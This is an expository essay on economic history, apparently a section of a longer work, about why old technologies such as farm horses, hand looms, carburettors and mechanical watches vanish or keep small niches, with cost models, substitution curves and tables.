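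The driver's wage probably mattered most. A team can't plough without someone to drive it, and the driver has to be paid before the horses have earned anything. Let *c* be the full cost of doing a job by tractor, including the tractor's driver, *h* the hours the job takes with a team, and *w* the driver's hourly wage. The most a team can earn per hour while matching the tractor is

r = c / h − w

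The cost of using a tractor limits what a team of horses can earn, much as factory cloth limited a hand weaver's pay, except that the driver's wage comes out first. Suppose a tractor can do a job for $2.50 and a team of two horses takes five hours to do it. The team's work is then worth at most 50 cents an hour. If the driver earns 30 cents an hour, about what Californian farmers paid for looking after horses, 20 cents is left, just enough to cover the upkeep of two of Adams's horses.

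If the tractor's cost then falls to $2, the team's work is worth 40 cents an hour. The driver's wage is still 30 cents, which leaves 10 cents for the horses' upkeep. Even with feed at half the price, that upkeep is about 14 cents, so the team loses about 4 cents an hour. A 20 per cent fall in the cost of tractor work has outweighed a 50 per cent fall in the price of feed. Higher wages would also make the team less competitive, because it needs more of a driver's time than the tractor does for the same work.

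### Does the evidence fit?

Horses took up a lot of people's time, both in the stable and in the field, and cheaper hay did nothing to reduce it. By official estimates, tractors saved American farmers about 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of animal care in 1944, compared with 1917–21. Caring for horses still took 792 million hours in 1944, and this fell to 109 million by 1960. Farmers spent only about 100 million more hours repairing and maintaining tractors and their equipment.

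English costs support the same conclusion. According to Evans, a man with a horse cost about three-fifths as much per hour as a man with a tractor, so the tractor was cheaper whenever it did more than 1.7 times as much work in an hour. If feed had been free and the man earned 2s an hour, the tractor would have needed to do about 2.2 times as much. Evans thought that a man with a tractor usually did so much more work that the tractor was far more economical. Free feed would therefore have made the horse cheaper only in jobs where the two were already fairly close in cost.

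Tractor adoption is harder to tie to any single cost. Using figures for American states from 1920 to 1959, Olmstead and Rhode estimate that falls in tractor and fuel costs relative to farm wages explain 22 per cent of the rise in the odds that a farm had a tractor. Growth in farm size explains another 8 per cent. Most of the rest appears only as a change over time, which would include better tractors and farmers learning about them. Better tractors reduce the cost of a job even at the same price, so this result fits an explanation based on cost, but the estimates don't isolate the effect of better tractors.

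Horse prices suggest that Clark's version treats two stages as one. People don't buy an animal that will cost more than it earns, unless they want it for meat or company. Horses had lost half their value by 1925, but people still paid for them, so buyers evidently expected most of them to cover their feed and care. At that stage, horses could no longer cover the cost of raising their replacements. Later, at different times on different farms, they failed to cover even their daily upkeep.

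The price of feed could also fall only so far, because the land that supplied it had other uses. Land that had grown hay and oats could grow food for people, and most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses had used went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

Owners did not always act on these sums. Only 6 per cent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940 went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share stayed below half even at its later peak. Many farmers let old animals live out their lives after machines had replaced them.

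### The last jobs on English farms

By 1950, horses supplied 5 per cent of the pulling power on farms in England and Wales, down from 39 per cent in 1939. In Evans's survey, horses spent 62 per cent of their working hours carting. A horse and cart was nearly as fast as a tractor when the driver had to keep stopping to load, for example when taking fodder to livestock. Horses also worked on wet land where a tractor would damage the soil, and ploughed awkward corners. On a farm with one tractor, a horse let the farmer do two jobs at once.

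Evans hoped that a tractor and a horse might be a better combination than two tractors on many small farms. The costs he collected support this for some jobs, but working with horses depended on blacksmiths and implements that were disappearing. Village blacksmiths were retiring without successors, so farmers had to travel miles to get a horse shod. When horse-drawn implements wore out, farmers replaced them with tractor ones. In the wet spring of 1951, many farmers would have liked to sow with horses but no longer had horse-drawn drills.

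Horses were losing even carting work to tractors. Between 1946 and 1950 the number of tractor trailers rose from 79,000 to 221,000, while wagons and carts fell from 596,000 to 404,000. The number of horses doing farm work fell from 289,000 in June 1950 to 248,000 a year later, according to Hansard (1951). Britain's last railway horse retired in 1967.

### Where horses, donkeys and mules remain

The United States still has millions of horses, but few of them work. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and other equines at the start of 1999, about 19 per cent of the 1910 total. More than 3.2 million lived on farms, which was more than in 1960, and people kept almost all of them for recreation. The American Horse Council, a trade body, estimated that the country had 7.2 million horses in 2017, including 3.1 million for recreation, 1.2 million each for showing and racing, and about 540,000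 for work. The number of working horses was equal to about 2 per cent of the 1910 total. Many of them are on cattle ranches, where a rider can cross rough ground and turn quickly to follow a cow.

Riders and racegoers want a horse, so a cheaper engine is not a substitute. These horses don't have to cover the cost of their feed by pulling anything, because their owners pay for it from other income or, in racing, hope to recover it through prizes and breeding fees.

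Amish farms, by contrast, keep draught horses because most Amish churches forbid their members to pull implements through the fields with tractors, partly to keep farms small and neighbours dependent on each other. Amish farmers still sell their milk and vegetables at prices that farmers with tractors help to set. Their families make up the difference by working long hours, and having a large family helps. The horses stay in work only while the farms can support the people who drive them, and many Amish households have left farming for carpentry and other trades as land has become more expensive.

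Most of the world's working horses, donkeys and mules are in poorer countries. Animal welfare charities commonly put their number at around 100 million, though this can only be a rough estimate. They carry water, firewood and crops, pull carts and ploughs, and haul bricks. Tractors reached these countries late. United Nations figures that Evans reprints show that in 1948–49 animals supplied 98 per cent of farm pulling power in Africa and 99.9 per cent in the Far East, against 24.5 per cent in North America. Those figures include oxen and buffalo, and they understate the importance of tractors by counting each one as only six horses.

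Low wages help keep these animals in use, as they do Indian hand looms. Where a driver's time is cheap, a donkey cart's slow pace costs its owner little, and feed may cost almost nothing if the donkey can graze on rough land. A tractor needs fuel, spare parts and enough land to keep it busy, and a family with two acres may have none of these. Mules can also use mountain paths that no vehicle can. Higher wages and larger farms would remove all of these advantages except the last, which a new road could end.

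Rich countries have had such niches too. Edgerton notes that Finland's horse population peaked only in the 1950s, because loggers used horses in the forests.

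## How often do old technologies disappear, and how much of them remains?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, believes that old technologies almost never die out. He says that no "species" of technology has ever gone extinct worldwide, meaning that somebody somewhere still makes new examples of each one.

Kelly tested the idea on an 1898 mail-order catalogue from the American retailer Montgomery Ward. He picked one of its 600 pages, which showed farm implements, because he expected these to be harder to find than lamps, clocks or hammers. He then searched the web for newly made versions of each item. According to *Immortal Technologies*, a post on his blog The Technium, he found all of them. Boing Boing's report on a talk he gave in 2006 mentions hand ploughs, corn shellers and lard presses. When a historian of technology objected that nobody made steam cars any more, Kelly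 found people selling enough new parts for Stanley steamers to build a whole car.

In 2011 Robert Krulwich, a science correspondent for the American radio network NPR, told Kelly he could find a counterexample in half an hour. He tried carbon paper, steam-car parts, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from Montgomery Ward's 1895 catalogue. He admitted in a post on the website of KUNC, a public radio station, that people were still making all of them, so he asked his audience for help.

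Two farm-magazine editors joined the search for tools that had disappeared. Gas Engine Magazine's *Tools never die?* describes how they found none in the 1895 catalogue or an 1897 one from Sears Roebuck, and then turned to a guide to tools that readers had sent in because they weren't sure what the tools were for. The guide was a better place to look, because thousands of people bought the tools in a mail-order catalogue and somebody probably remembers how to make and use them.

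Krulwich chose three finalists from his audience's suggestions, and Kelly offered a living relative of each:

| Nominee | What it was | Kelly's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Corvus | A spiked Roman bridge for boarding enemy ships | Boats still have gangplanks |
| Ferrite memory cores | Magnetic parts that stored data in early computers and jukeboxes | Firms make ferrite cores for other uses |
| Radium suppositories | A radioactive quack remedy | Doctors use radioactive devices in the rectum |

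Krulwich conceded. Kelly allowed, in The Technium's *Technologies Don’t Go Extinct*, that the dispute might be "a game of semantics".

### How broad is a species of technology?

Whether these three finalists have disappeared depends largely on how we define them. A corvus pinned an enemy ship in place so that soldiers could storm it, while a gangplank lets passengers walk ashore. If both count as bridges for getting on and off ships, the technology is still widely used, but spiked boarding bridges for warships died out long ago. Biologists can ask whether two animals interbreed, but no comparable test settles where one kind of tool ends and another begins. Depending on how broadly we draw the categories, we could conclude that nothing ever disappears or that almost everything does.

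Techdirt's *Do Tools Ever Die Off?* points out that Kelly had made two different claims. One was that species of technology survive, which allows a safer or more efficient successor to count as the same technology. But he also seemed to say that every individual tool is still made new, and the fact that people still make gangplanks doesn't show that anyone still makes the corvus.

Kelly himself named two probable losses. Greek fire was an incendiary weapon whose recipe nobody has recovered. The Incas kept accounts on knotted strings called quipu, some of which survive, but people have mostly forgotten how to use them. In both cases, people lost the knowledge needed to make or use the technology. Places Journal's *Extinct* points out that people can in theory revive anything they still understand. Kelly's test would count a revived technology as surviving, however long it had been out of use.

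Even when nobody disputes the categories, the test reveals little about how much of a technology is left. Kelly reports that about 5,000 American hobbyists chip arrowheads and spear points from stone, making more than a million a year. These hobbyists are roughly one American in 60,000, and hardly any of them need the points for hunting. Kelly also says that working farms, which were the market for a company making corn shellers in 1898, have entirely given up tools like those in the catalogue. He suspects that the remaining buyers are gardeners, the Amish and people who have moved back to the land.

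A technology can also fail Kelly's test while people still depend on it. The US Air Force flies B-52 bombers, although Boeing built the last one in 1962.

### Measuring use instead of invention

Kelly cites David Edgerton's *The Shock of the Old* (2006) in support and sums up its message as "old technologies don't die", which is not quite Edgerton's argument. Edgerton wants historians to study which technologies people use, and how much, instead of when each was invented. In his account, technologies disappear and sometimes come back. Cable television declined in the 1950s and returned in the 1980s. American condom sales fell rapidly in the early 1960s as the contraceptive pill spread, and Edgerton treats contraception as an example of an "old" technology that later re-emerged.

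Dating technologies by their invention makes old ones seem obsolete much too early. Edgerton finds that a technology's use typically peaks decades after it first appears. Britain burned much more coal in the 1950s than in the 1850s, and the world burned more in 2000 than in 1950. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. Armies kept using horses long after engines were available. The Independent's *The Shock of the Old, by David Edgerton* reports that the British Army began the First World War with 25,000 horses and ended it with over half a million, and that the German army had 1.2 million in the Second.

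An old technology with millions of users may still be easy to replace if a slightly better one is available. Edgerton borrows a measure from economic historians, who value a technology by how much better it is than the best alternative. Robert Fogel used this method to estimate that railways added less than 5 per cent to American output in 1890, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the traffic.

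Total use of a technology can also rise while its market share falls. Coal use grew through most of the twentieth century even as oil and gas took a growing share of the world's energy. To see whether an old technology is settling into a niche, it helps to compare its actual share with the share it would have had without one.

### A model in which the old technology vanishes

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula for how a new technology takes over a market. If *f* is the new technology's share at time *t*, then

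f / (1 − f) = exp[2α(t − t0)]

Here *t0* is the midpoint, when each technology has half the market, and α sets the speed. The formula follows from assuming that the new share grows at a rate proportional both to itself and to the share still left to win:

df/dt = 2α × f × (1 − f)

Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest at the midpoint and slow again near the end, which gives an S-shaped curve. Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list the assumptions behind the curve, including that new technologies often completely replace older ones and that the speed never changes once replacement is under way.

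Suppose the new technology takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the market. The ratio of new to old rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so 2α is the natural logarithm of 81 divided by 30, or about 0.146. The ratio then grows ninefold every 15 years:

| Years after the midpoint | Old technology's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 30 | 1.2% |
| 45 | 0.14% |
| 60 | 0.015% |

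If the old technology still has 1 per cent of the market after 60 years, its share is more than 60 times what the formula predicts. This suggests that the technology has a niche, especially if its share has stopped falling.

A niche that small is very hard to detect earlier in the replacement. Suppose 1 per cent of buyers will never switch and everyone else follows the curve. Fifteen years after the midpoint, the new technology has 89.1 per cent of the market instead of 90, a difference that ordinary errors in the data could easily hide. A good fit through the middle of a replacement therefore can't show whether the old technology will vanish or keep a small niche.

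Fisher and Pry tested their formula on 17 replacements, which Peterka lists in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (1977), and it fitted them well. Open-hearth furnaces took 42 years to go from a 10 per cent share to a 90 per cent share against the older Bessemer process for making steel, and organic insecticides took 19 years against inorganic ones. The main exception was synthetic rubber, which spread faster than the formula predicted because governments promoted it during the Second World War.

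But in 1971 many of these replacements were still years from complete. Plastic flooring had reached the midpoint of replacing hardwood only in 1966, and water-based house paint had reached its midpoint in 1967. The midpoint for plastic replacing metal in cars was 1981, ten years after the paper came out.

Some of those predictions have since failed. Cars are still mostly metal, and Americans now eat more butter than margarine, which was predicted to replace it. Fisher and Pry's figures for rubber, a midpoint in 1956 and a takeover time of 58 years, imply that natural rubber should have about 0.5 per cent of the market today, but it has more than two-fifths of the world market. The comparison is rough if their figures covered only the United States, but that would not explain such a large gap.

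But a share above the curve doesn't always mean that an old technology has found a niche. In Fisher and Pry's curve for steel, the basic oxygen furnace overtakes the older open hearth in 1968, with a takeover time of 10.5 years. On that curve, the open hearth's share of the two processes' combined output would fall to about 0.02 per cent by 1988. American steelworks were still making a few per cent of the country's steel in open hearths that year, but only in plants they already owned, and they closed the last ones in the early 1990s.

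### Did later tests support the model?

The best-known later test used world energy. Cesare Marchetti, a physicist, extended the model in the 1970s to several fuels competing at once and found that it fitted more than a century of data. He believed that wars and other shocks hardly disturbed the trend. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared his forecast with what had happened by the end of the century:

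| Fuel | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | About 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% |

The market shares had barely moved since the mid-1980s. Coal kept two and a half times its predicted share, which is far too large to call a niche.

Devezas and colleagues defend a version of the model by treating energy efficiency as another competitor, since better insulation replaces some of the oil that would have heated a house. With efficiency included, they again find the old pattern of replacement. The idea is reasonable, but adding a competitor after a forecast has failed makes the model harder to disprove. Modis (2024) refitted the model to data since 1965 and found a significantly different pattern from the previous hundred years, in which coal and oil together steadily lost share to natural gas and renewables. If the model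 needs refitting, its speed of replacement wasn't constant.

Dattée (2017), in *Convex drops in technological substitutions*, finds that in many cases sales of an old technology drop suddenly instead of tailing off smoothly as the standard models predict. Dattée and colleagues had earlier given video cassettes and DVDs as one example.

The rise of new technologies looks more regular. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found S-curves of very similar shape. But a technology that levels off at 80 per cent of a market can trace the same shape as one that levels off at 100, so we can't infer from this regularity what happened to the older technologies. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves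 are empirical regularities, not universal laws, and warns against mistaking growth in one technology's total stock for the replacement of another.

### How many occupations has automation eliminated?

Occupations seem to have survived well. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and could attribute only one disappearance, that of elevator operator, largely to automation. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that he attributed another 32 disappearances to falling demand and five to obsolete technology. In all, 38 of the 271 occupations disappeared, or 14 per cent.

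Bessen defines automation narrowly, as a machine taking over tasks within an occupation. He classes telegraph operators as obsolete instead, because customers stopped wanting telegrams, although they stopped because of new technology. If the five obsolete occupations are counted along with elevator operators, technology eliminated six, and it may have helped eliminate some of the 32 as well.

The count also ignores size, so an occupation with a hundred people left survives just as one with a million does. Bessen notes that there are fewer telephone operators than there were, but they don't appear among the occupations that automation eliminated. The Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* calls the automation of their work one of the largest automation shocks to young workers in modern history. Farming is also still an occupation, but Wyatt and Hecker (2006), in *Occupational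 Changes*, list farmers among the groups that declined between 1910 and 2000, along with labourers and household servants. Over the same period, professional, managerial, clerical, sales and most service workers grew from a quarter of American employment to three quarters.

Census categories raise the same difficulty as Kelly's species. Bessen reports that machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cheaper cloth sold in much larger quantities. Those jobs were increasingly at power looms, so a census with a single line for weavers would have shown a growing occupation while British hand-loom weavers were almost disappearing. Bessen (2019) explains in *Automation and Jobs* that the growth ended once people had as much of such goods as they wanted, and further automation then reduced employment.

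An occupation can also keep its name while its work changes. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) estimates that most Americans now work in kinds of jobs added since 1940. Counting the old census titles that survive doesn't show this change.

Bessen's count is good evidence only that machines rarely took over every task in an occupation between 1950 and 2010. This matters because partial automation, unlike complete automation, can increase employment, as it did in weaving. Bessen allowed that artificial intelligence might one day automate whole jobs, but in 2016 he didn't expect that to happen soon in more than a few occupations.

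### How much was left?

Two more recent technologies, the telegram and the slide rule, came closer to vanishing than most of the cases in earlier sections. Western Union, the main American telegraph company, handled about 200 million telegrams in 1929 and about 20,000 in 2005, and ended the service in 2006. Smaller firms still deliver telegrams, so the telegram passes Kelly's test. Engineers relied on slide rules until pocket scientific calculators appeared in 1972, and the leading American manufacturer stopped making slide rules within a few years. Pilots can still buy a circular slide rule for working out fuel and wind, and many learn to use one in training.

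| Old technology | At or near its peak | What remained | Residual share | Why some remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone cutting tools | Nearly universal before metal | Hobbyists, and some everyday use in New Guinea | Close to zero | Enjoyment, ceremony and small jobs |
| Cotton hand looms, Britain | 240,000 weavers in the 1820s | 3,000 weavers in 1862 | 1.25% of weavers | Fine cloth and small orders |
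| Hand looms, India | No reliable figure | 2.67 million weavers in 2019–20 | About 15% of cloth in the 2010s | Low wages, special cloth and state support |
| Sailing cargo ships | At least 5 million net tons in 1900 | Dozens of small cargo and fishing vessels in 2024 | Close to zero | Customers who want cleaner transport |
| Working horses, United States | 27.5 million horses and mules in 1910 | About 540,000 horses in 2017 | 2% of animals | Ranch work and Amish farming |
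| Telegrams, United States | 200 million in 1929 | 20,000 in 2005 | 0.01% of messages | Novelty and formal occasions |
| Slide rules | Standard equipment for engineers until the 1970s | Mainly pilots' circular rules | Probably close to zero | No need for a battery |

Some of these shares count workers or animals, and others count output. Starting from 1900 understates the decline of sailing ships. The 1910 figure for horses includes some that did no work, but the choice of which horses to count today matters more. Including horses kept for recreation, showing and racing would raise the share from 2 per cent to 26 per cent.

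India's hand looms are the clear exception. Anyone who looked only at Britain would have concluded that hand weaving was finished by the 1860s.

### Would a fair sample look different?

Nobody has a random sample of old technologies, so there is no reliable figure for how often they disappear. The available examples are biased in several directions.

Some biases make survival look too common. A technique that died without leaving an object or a written record can't be on a list of extinct technologies. Catalogues over-represent tools that sold well. Edgerton adds that most inventions never come into use, and that historians concentrate on the ones that later became important. A full list of technologies would include many that disappeared before they replaced anything.

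Other biases make replacement look too common. Researchers who study replacement tend to choose cases in which the new technology replaced the old one, or seemed about to. Stone axes, hand looms, sailing ships and farm horses are famous partly because their use fell so far. Radio and the bicycle also faced newer rivals, but each kept a huge market.

Some new technologies gain a share of the market and then lose it. Edgerton reports that in the early 1900s petrol cars were briefly less common in the United States than steam or electric ones. Electric vehicles made up about 20 per cent of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918. Petrol cars then dominated for most of a century before electric cars returned. Anyone who treated the Berlin share as the start of a Fisher–Pry curve would have wrongly expected petrol taxis to disappear.

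Whether old technologies usually survived therefore depends on what counts as survival. If one maker or user anywhere is enough, most survived. All seven technologies in the table meet that standard, and Kelly's critics struggled to find any that clearly did not.

Old technologies usually almost disappeared when a substitute could do all their work more cheaply. In five of the seven cases, the old technology's remaining share was 2 per cent or less, and the same is probably true of slide rules. Much more remained when the substitute could do only part of the work, as with horses after the railway and natural rubber after synthetic rubber.

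There are far fewer figures on whether the old technique still supported the people or animals that had depended on it. Where figures exist, most of those people and animals could no longer live by it, though a minority of skilled British hand weavers could for a time. India's hand looms have by far the largest remaining workforce in the table, but most of the households that work them are very poor.

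## What lets an old technology keep a niche?

Old technologies keep niches partly because buyers differ. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, argue that a new technology can reveal differences between buyers that nobody had reason to notice before. When pagers were the usual way to reach someone on the move, a plumber and a hospital might both have bought them for different reasons, and the difference didn't affect sales. Once mobile phones arrived, the plumber was better off with a phone, but the hospital had reasons to keep its pagers.

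A firm that stays with the old product can respond by "racing" or by "retreat". Racing means improving the product to hold off the new one. The sailing-ship effect, if it exists, is racing by a whole industry. Retreat means giving up most of the market and repositioning the product for people who still have a use for it, in the same market or a new one.

### Why some buyers stay

Hospitals kept one-way pagers because their low-powered signals worked better around complex medical equipment and interfered with it less. *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies* (Klein, 2009) takes this example and two others from Adner and Snow: calligraphers who prefer fountain pens and music lovers who prefer vinyl records. Needles for the best turntables sold for thousands of dollars.

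A firm can also retreat because it lacks the resources to do anything else. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* describes another of Adner and Snow's cases, a maker of the lithography equipment that prints circuits onto chips. A restructuring had left it short of resources, so it decided not to compete in the next generation of the technology. Adner and Snow don't recommend this to most firms.

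In *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, Adner and Levinthal describe more exactly how buyers differ. Each buyer has a functionality threshold, the lowest performance they will accept at any price. A machinist who drills high-precision parts has no use for an inaccurate drill press, however cheap it is. Each buyer also has a limit on what they will pay for a product that just meets the threshold. Improvements above the threshold still add value, but each adds less than the last.

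Adner and Levinthal built a computer simulation to study how firms develop a single technology for such buyers, not how one technology replaces another. But their thresholds help explain two kinds of niche. In the first, the new product falls below a buyer's threshold in some respect, so the buyer won't switch even if it is free. A phone that disturbed medical equipment would fall below a hospital's threshold, for example. In the second, both products meet the buyer's thresholds and the old one is cheaper.

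The second kind is fragile, because being good enough protects an old product only while it is cheaper by a wide enough margin. Suppose a buyer values the old product at £30 and the new one at £45. If they cost £20 and £40, the buyer gains £10 from the old one and only £5 from the new one, and so keeps buying the old one. If the new product's price then falls to £30, the buyer gains £15 from it, and the old product would have to sell for less than £15 to compete. Adner and Levinthal note that the average price of a personal computer stayed at about $2,000 from 1992 to 1996 while computing power more than quadrupled. Buyers who were already satisfied would not pay more for a faster machine, but they still chose it at the same price.

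The hospital has a stronger reason to keep pagers, but only while the problem with phones lasts. In 2019 the British government told hospitals in England to stop using pagers for non-emergency communication by the end of 2021.

An old technology can also keep a niche in places that suit it, whoever the buyers are. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025) studied the spread of steam power among American mills and found that improvements in steam brought more growth to counties with less potential for water power. Good rivers gave other counties an advantage that engine makers couldn't copy. But many small firms opened with water power and then found it costly to switch, so water kept gaining new users who later became stuck with it. New purchases are usually a better guide to a niche than equipment in service, but here they would have overstated how many mills were better off with water in the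 long run.

### When decline looks like improvement

Old technologies often seem to improve just as a new one threatens them. The usual explanation is that frightened managers invest in improvements. Rita McGrath, a writer on business strategy, summarises a 2008 article in which Snow found two other causes. One is that makers of the old product borrow parts and ideas from the new one. The other is that the buyers whom the old technology served worst leave first, which raises its average performance among those who remain.

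Suppose an old machine does three jobs equally often, at £10, £20 and £30 each, for an average cost of £20. If a new machine takes over the £30 job, the old one's average falls to £15. If it then takes over the £20 job, the average falls to £10, even though the old machine itself hasn't changed. The average size of sailing ships may have risen for the same reason. To see whether a technology has improved, we need to compare its performance at the same job before and after.

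The averages can be misleading, as American steelmaking shows. Mini-mills, which melt scrap, took the cheap end of the market from the integrated mills, which make steel from ore. The integrated mills' results improved because the steel they still sold had higher margins, but the improvement did not last, and the industry later went through a massive restructuring.

Some of this improvement is real. In the 1980s, electronic fuel injection began to threaten carburettors, which mix fuel with air before it enters an engine. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, studied every firm in the carburettor industry over twenty years and found a burst of innovation that they call a "last gasp". Some firms built hybrids that combined the two technologies. Furr and Snow (2015), in *Intergenerational Hybrids*, found that what these firms learned from fuel injection improved their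 carburettors. Firms with better hybrids also later made better fuel injection products.

*Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, a study of the same industry between 1979 and 1992, credits hybrids and similar responses with improving carburettors and helping many firms survive, but finds that they only delayed replacement. According to the US Department of Energy, fuel injection went from 9 to 90 per cent of new American cars and light trucks in eight years, and reached 100 per cent two years later. The last new vehicles with carburettors were mainly cheap pickups and SUVs, according to Jalopnik's *This Was The Last Carbureted Engine Sold New In America*.

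By then, therefore, only the car buyers who cared most about price were still choosing carburettors, and eventually they switched too. Many of the carburettor makers survived the loss of this market, and knowing how to make hybrids of carburettors and fuel injection would have helped them move to fuel injection. Many lawnmowers and chainsaws still have carburettors, because a small, cheap engine gains less from electronic control.

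### How a shrinking market can pay better

A firm that stays with an old technology can eventually earn more than before, because its competitors leave. Xu Li, of the London School of Economics, studied makers of traditional Chinese medicine in China in the 1990s, using archival data and interviews with managers. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Sticking with old technology can be a strategic move*, the performance of firms that did not adopt new technology fell as the first competitors switched. It later recovered and rose above its earlier level once most competitors had left the old market, because the remaining firms had a near-monopoly over customers who preferred the old products.

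Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Stage | Total sales of the old product | Firms selling it | Sales per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Some customers switch | 600 | 10 | 60 |
| Most firms have left | 300 | 2 | 150 |

The two remaining firms each sell 50 per cent more than at the start, and may be able to charge more, but the market has shrunk by 70 per cent. If each worker still makes the same amount, 70 per cent of the jobs have gone, even though managers at the remaining firms could truthfully report record sales.

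Staying also works only if other firms leave. If all ten firms had stayed, each would have sold 30. Firms with loyal customers have the most reason to stay, so Li's result doesn't show that the firms that switched would have done equally well by staying.

The remaining firms can raise prices only so far, because customers who prefer the old product will pay only so much extra for it and high profits may tempt a former competitor to return. The Strategic Management Society compares Li's firms with Nokia, which kept selling flip phones after most of its rivals had moved to smartphones. In May 2023 daily searches for "Nokia flip phones" rose by 243 per cent, by the company's count, as young people became interested in simpler phones. A rise in searches is weak evidence of lasting demand, and any manufacturer that still knows how to make a basic phone could enter the market.

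### How mechanical watches came back

Swiss mechanical watches are the best-documented case of an old technology that recovered after a better one had replaced it. Mechanical watches run on a spring and gears. Quartz watches, which keep time with a battery and a vibrating crystal, are more accurate and have fewer parts. They reached the market in 1969, and their price fell by a factor of 100 during the 1970s. Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value dropped from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent in a decade, and by 1983 two thirds of Swiss watchmaking jobs had gone.

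Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, traced what happened next through 700 advertisements for Swiss watches and 115 interviews with people in the trade. Before 1983, 71 per cent of the advertisements made claims about a watch's usefulness. Later ones sold mechanical watches as luxury goods and family treasures. Patek Philippe told its customers that they were only looking after their watch for the next generation. The advertisements changed in other ways too:

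| Share of advertisements that mentioned | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical movement | 8% in 1984 | 78% in 2006 |
| The year the company began | 5% before 1983 | 28% in 1990–2008 |
| A connection with Switzerland | 18% in 1974 | 52% in 2006 |

By 2008 Switzerland again had 55 per cent of the world's watch exports by value. Only 4.3 million of the 26.1 million watches it made that year were mechanical, but their average export price was $2,612, compared with $211 for Swiss quartz watches. Mechanical watches made up 16.5 per cent of Swiss production by number and more than 70 per cent by value. Swiss mechanical watches were only about 0.4 per cent of the 1.2 billion watches made worldwide.

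Raffaelli argues that demand for mechanical watches returned partly because their meaning changed. The timing fits, but advertisements can follow demand as well as create it. Rich buyers were also becoming richer and more numerous in those decades, and they might have wanted expensive watches regardless of the advertising.

Quartz watches also helped mechanical ones survive. The Swatch, a plastic Swiss quartz watch launched in 1983, cost 80 per cent less to make than a typical mechanical watch. Its success gave the industry the money and confidence to invest in mechanical watches again. In the same year, the largest Swiss watch group merged with the trust that controlled production of watch parts and movements, as *The comeback of the Swiss watch industry on the world market* describes. The resulting company could sell both kinds of watch, so it did not have to rely on mechanical watches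 alone.

The recovery supported many jobs. Swiss watchmaking employed about 90,000 people in 1970, just over 30,000 in the mid-1980s and more than 50,000 by 2008, although these totals include people who made quartz watches.

The number of watches sold has since fallen. Switzerland exported 14.6 million in 2025, according to the Swiss government's SME Portal's *Watchmaking industry remains under pressure*, which is 44 per cent below its 2008 output. Mechanical watches can't account for most of that fall, because the fall is far larger than the 4.3 million mechanical watches made in 2008. In the first half of 2026, the number of mechanical watches exported at prices below 500 francs rose by 23.8 per cent, according to the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026*. The niche evidently includes people who can't spend thousands of dollars on a watch.

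### Niches that depend on the law

A government can keep an old technique in use by restricting its rival or subsidizing the old one. From 1951 to 2023, Oregon barred most drivers from filling their own tanks, which kept petrol-pump attendants in work decades after most other states had moved to self-service. India helps keep hand looms in use by subsidizing them and reserving certain products for them.

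This kind of support tends to become more expensive as the new method gets cheaper. Suppose a piece of cloth costs £40 by the old method and £30 by the new one, so a £10 subsidy makes them equal. If the new method's cost falls to £20, the subsidy has to double, even though the old method still costs £40. With a ban on the new method, customers pay the difference through higher prices. Either way, the niche lasts only while voters or officials are willing to impose a growing cost.

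The law can also close a niche by raising the standard a product has to meet. Adner and Levinthal point out that California required cleaner power stations than North Dakota did, so a plant that was acceptable in North Dakota could be unusable in California. America's last carburettor pickups faced a similar threat because the government was about to require onboard diagnostic equipment in new vehicles.

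### What closes a niche

Most niches that an old technology keeps by performing better disappear because engineers make the new technology more general, as they did with tractors and power looms. Each improvement takes away another group of the old technology's users.

The users who remain then face a second problem. They share the cost of parts, repairs and training with everyone else who uses the old technology, and that cost doesn't shrink in step with their numbers. If a parts factory costs *F* a year to keep open, each part costs *c* to make, and *n* users buy one part a year, the factory has to charge at least

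p = F / n + c

Suppose the factory costs £1 million a year and each part costs another £20 to make. A new technology attracts 40,000 of the old one's 50,000 users. Of the 10,000 who prefer to stay, 4,000 would pay up to £100 for a part, 3,000 up to £180 and 3,000 up to £300.

| Users | Price needed to cover costs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | £40 | Everyone buys |
| 10,000 | £120 | The 4,000 with a £100 limit leave |
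| 6,000 | £187 | The 3,000 with a £180 limit leave |
| 3,000 | £353 | The last 3,000 leave |

The niche collapses even though the new technology has not improved since the first 40,000 users left. No single price would cover the factory's fixed costs. The best price, £180, would bring in £960,000 after the cost of making the parts, which is £40,000 too little. If the factory could charge each user the most they would pay, it would have £1.64 million towards its fixed costs and could easily stay open.

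A niche can avoid this problem if somebody finds a cheaper way to support it. A machinist who could make the parts one at a time for £250 each would keep the last 3,000 users supplied without a factory. Owners can also take parts from scrapped machines until these run out. Sometimes another industry shares the cost, as quartz watches did for Swiss watchmaking. Stone flakes hardly face the problem, because people can make their own from a lump of flint.

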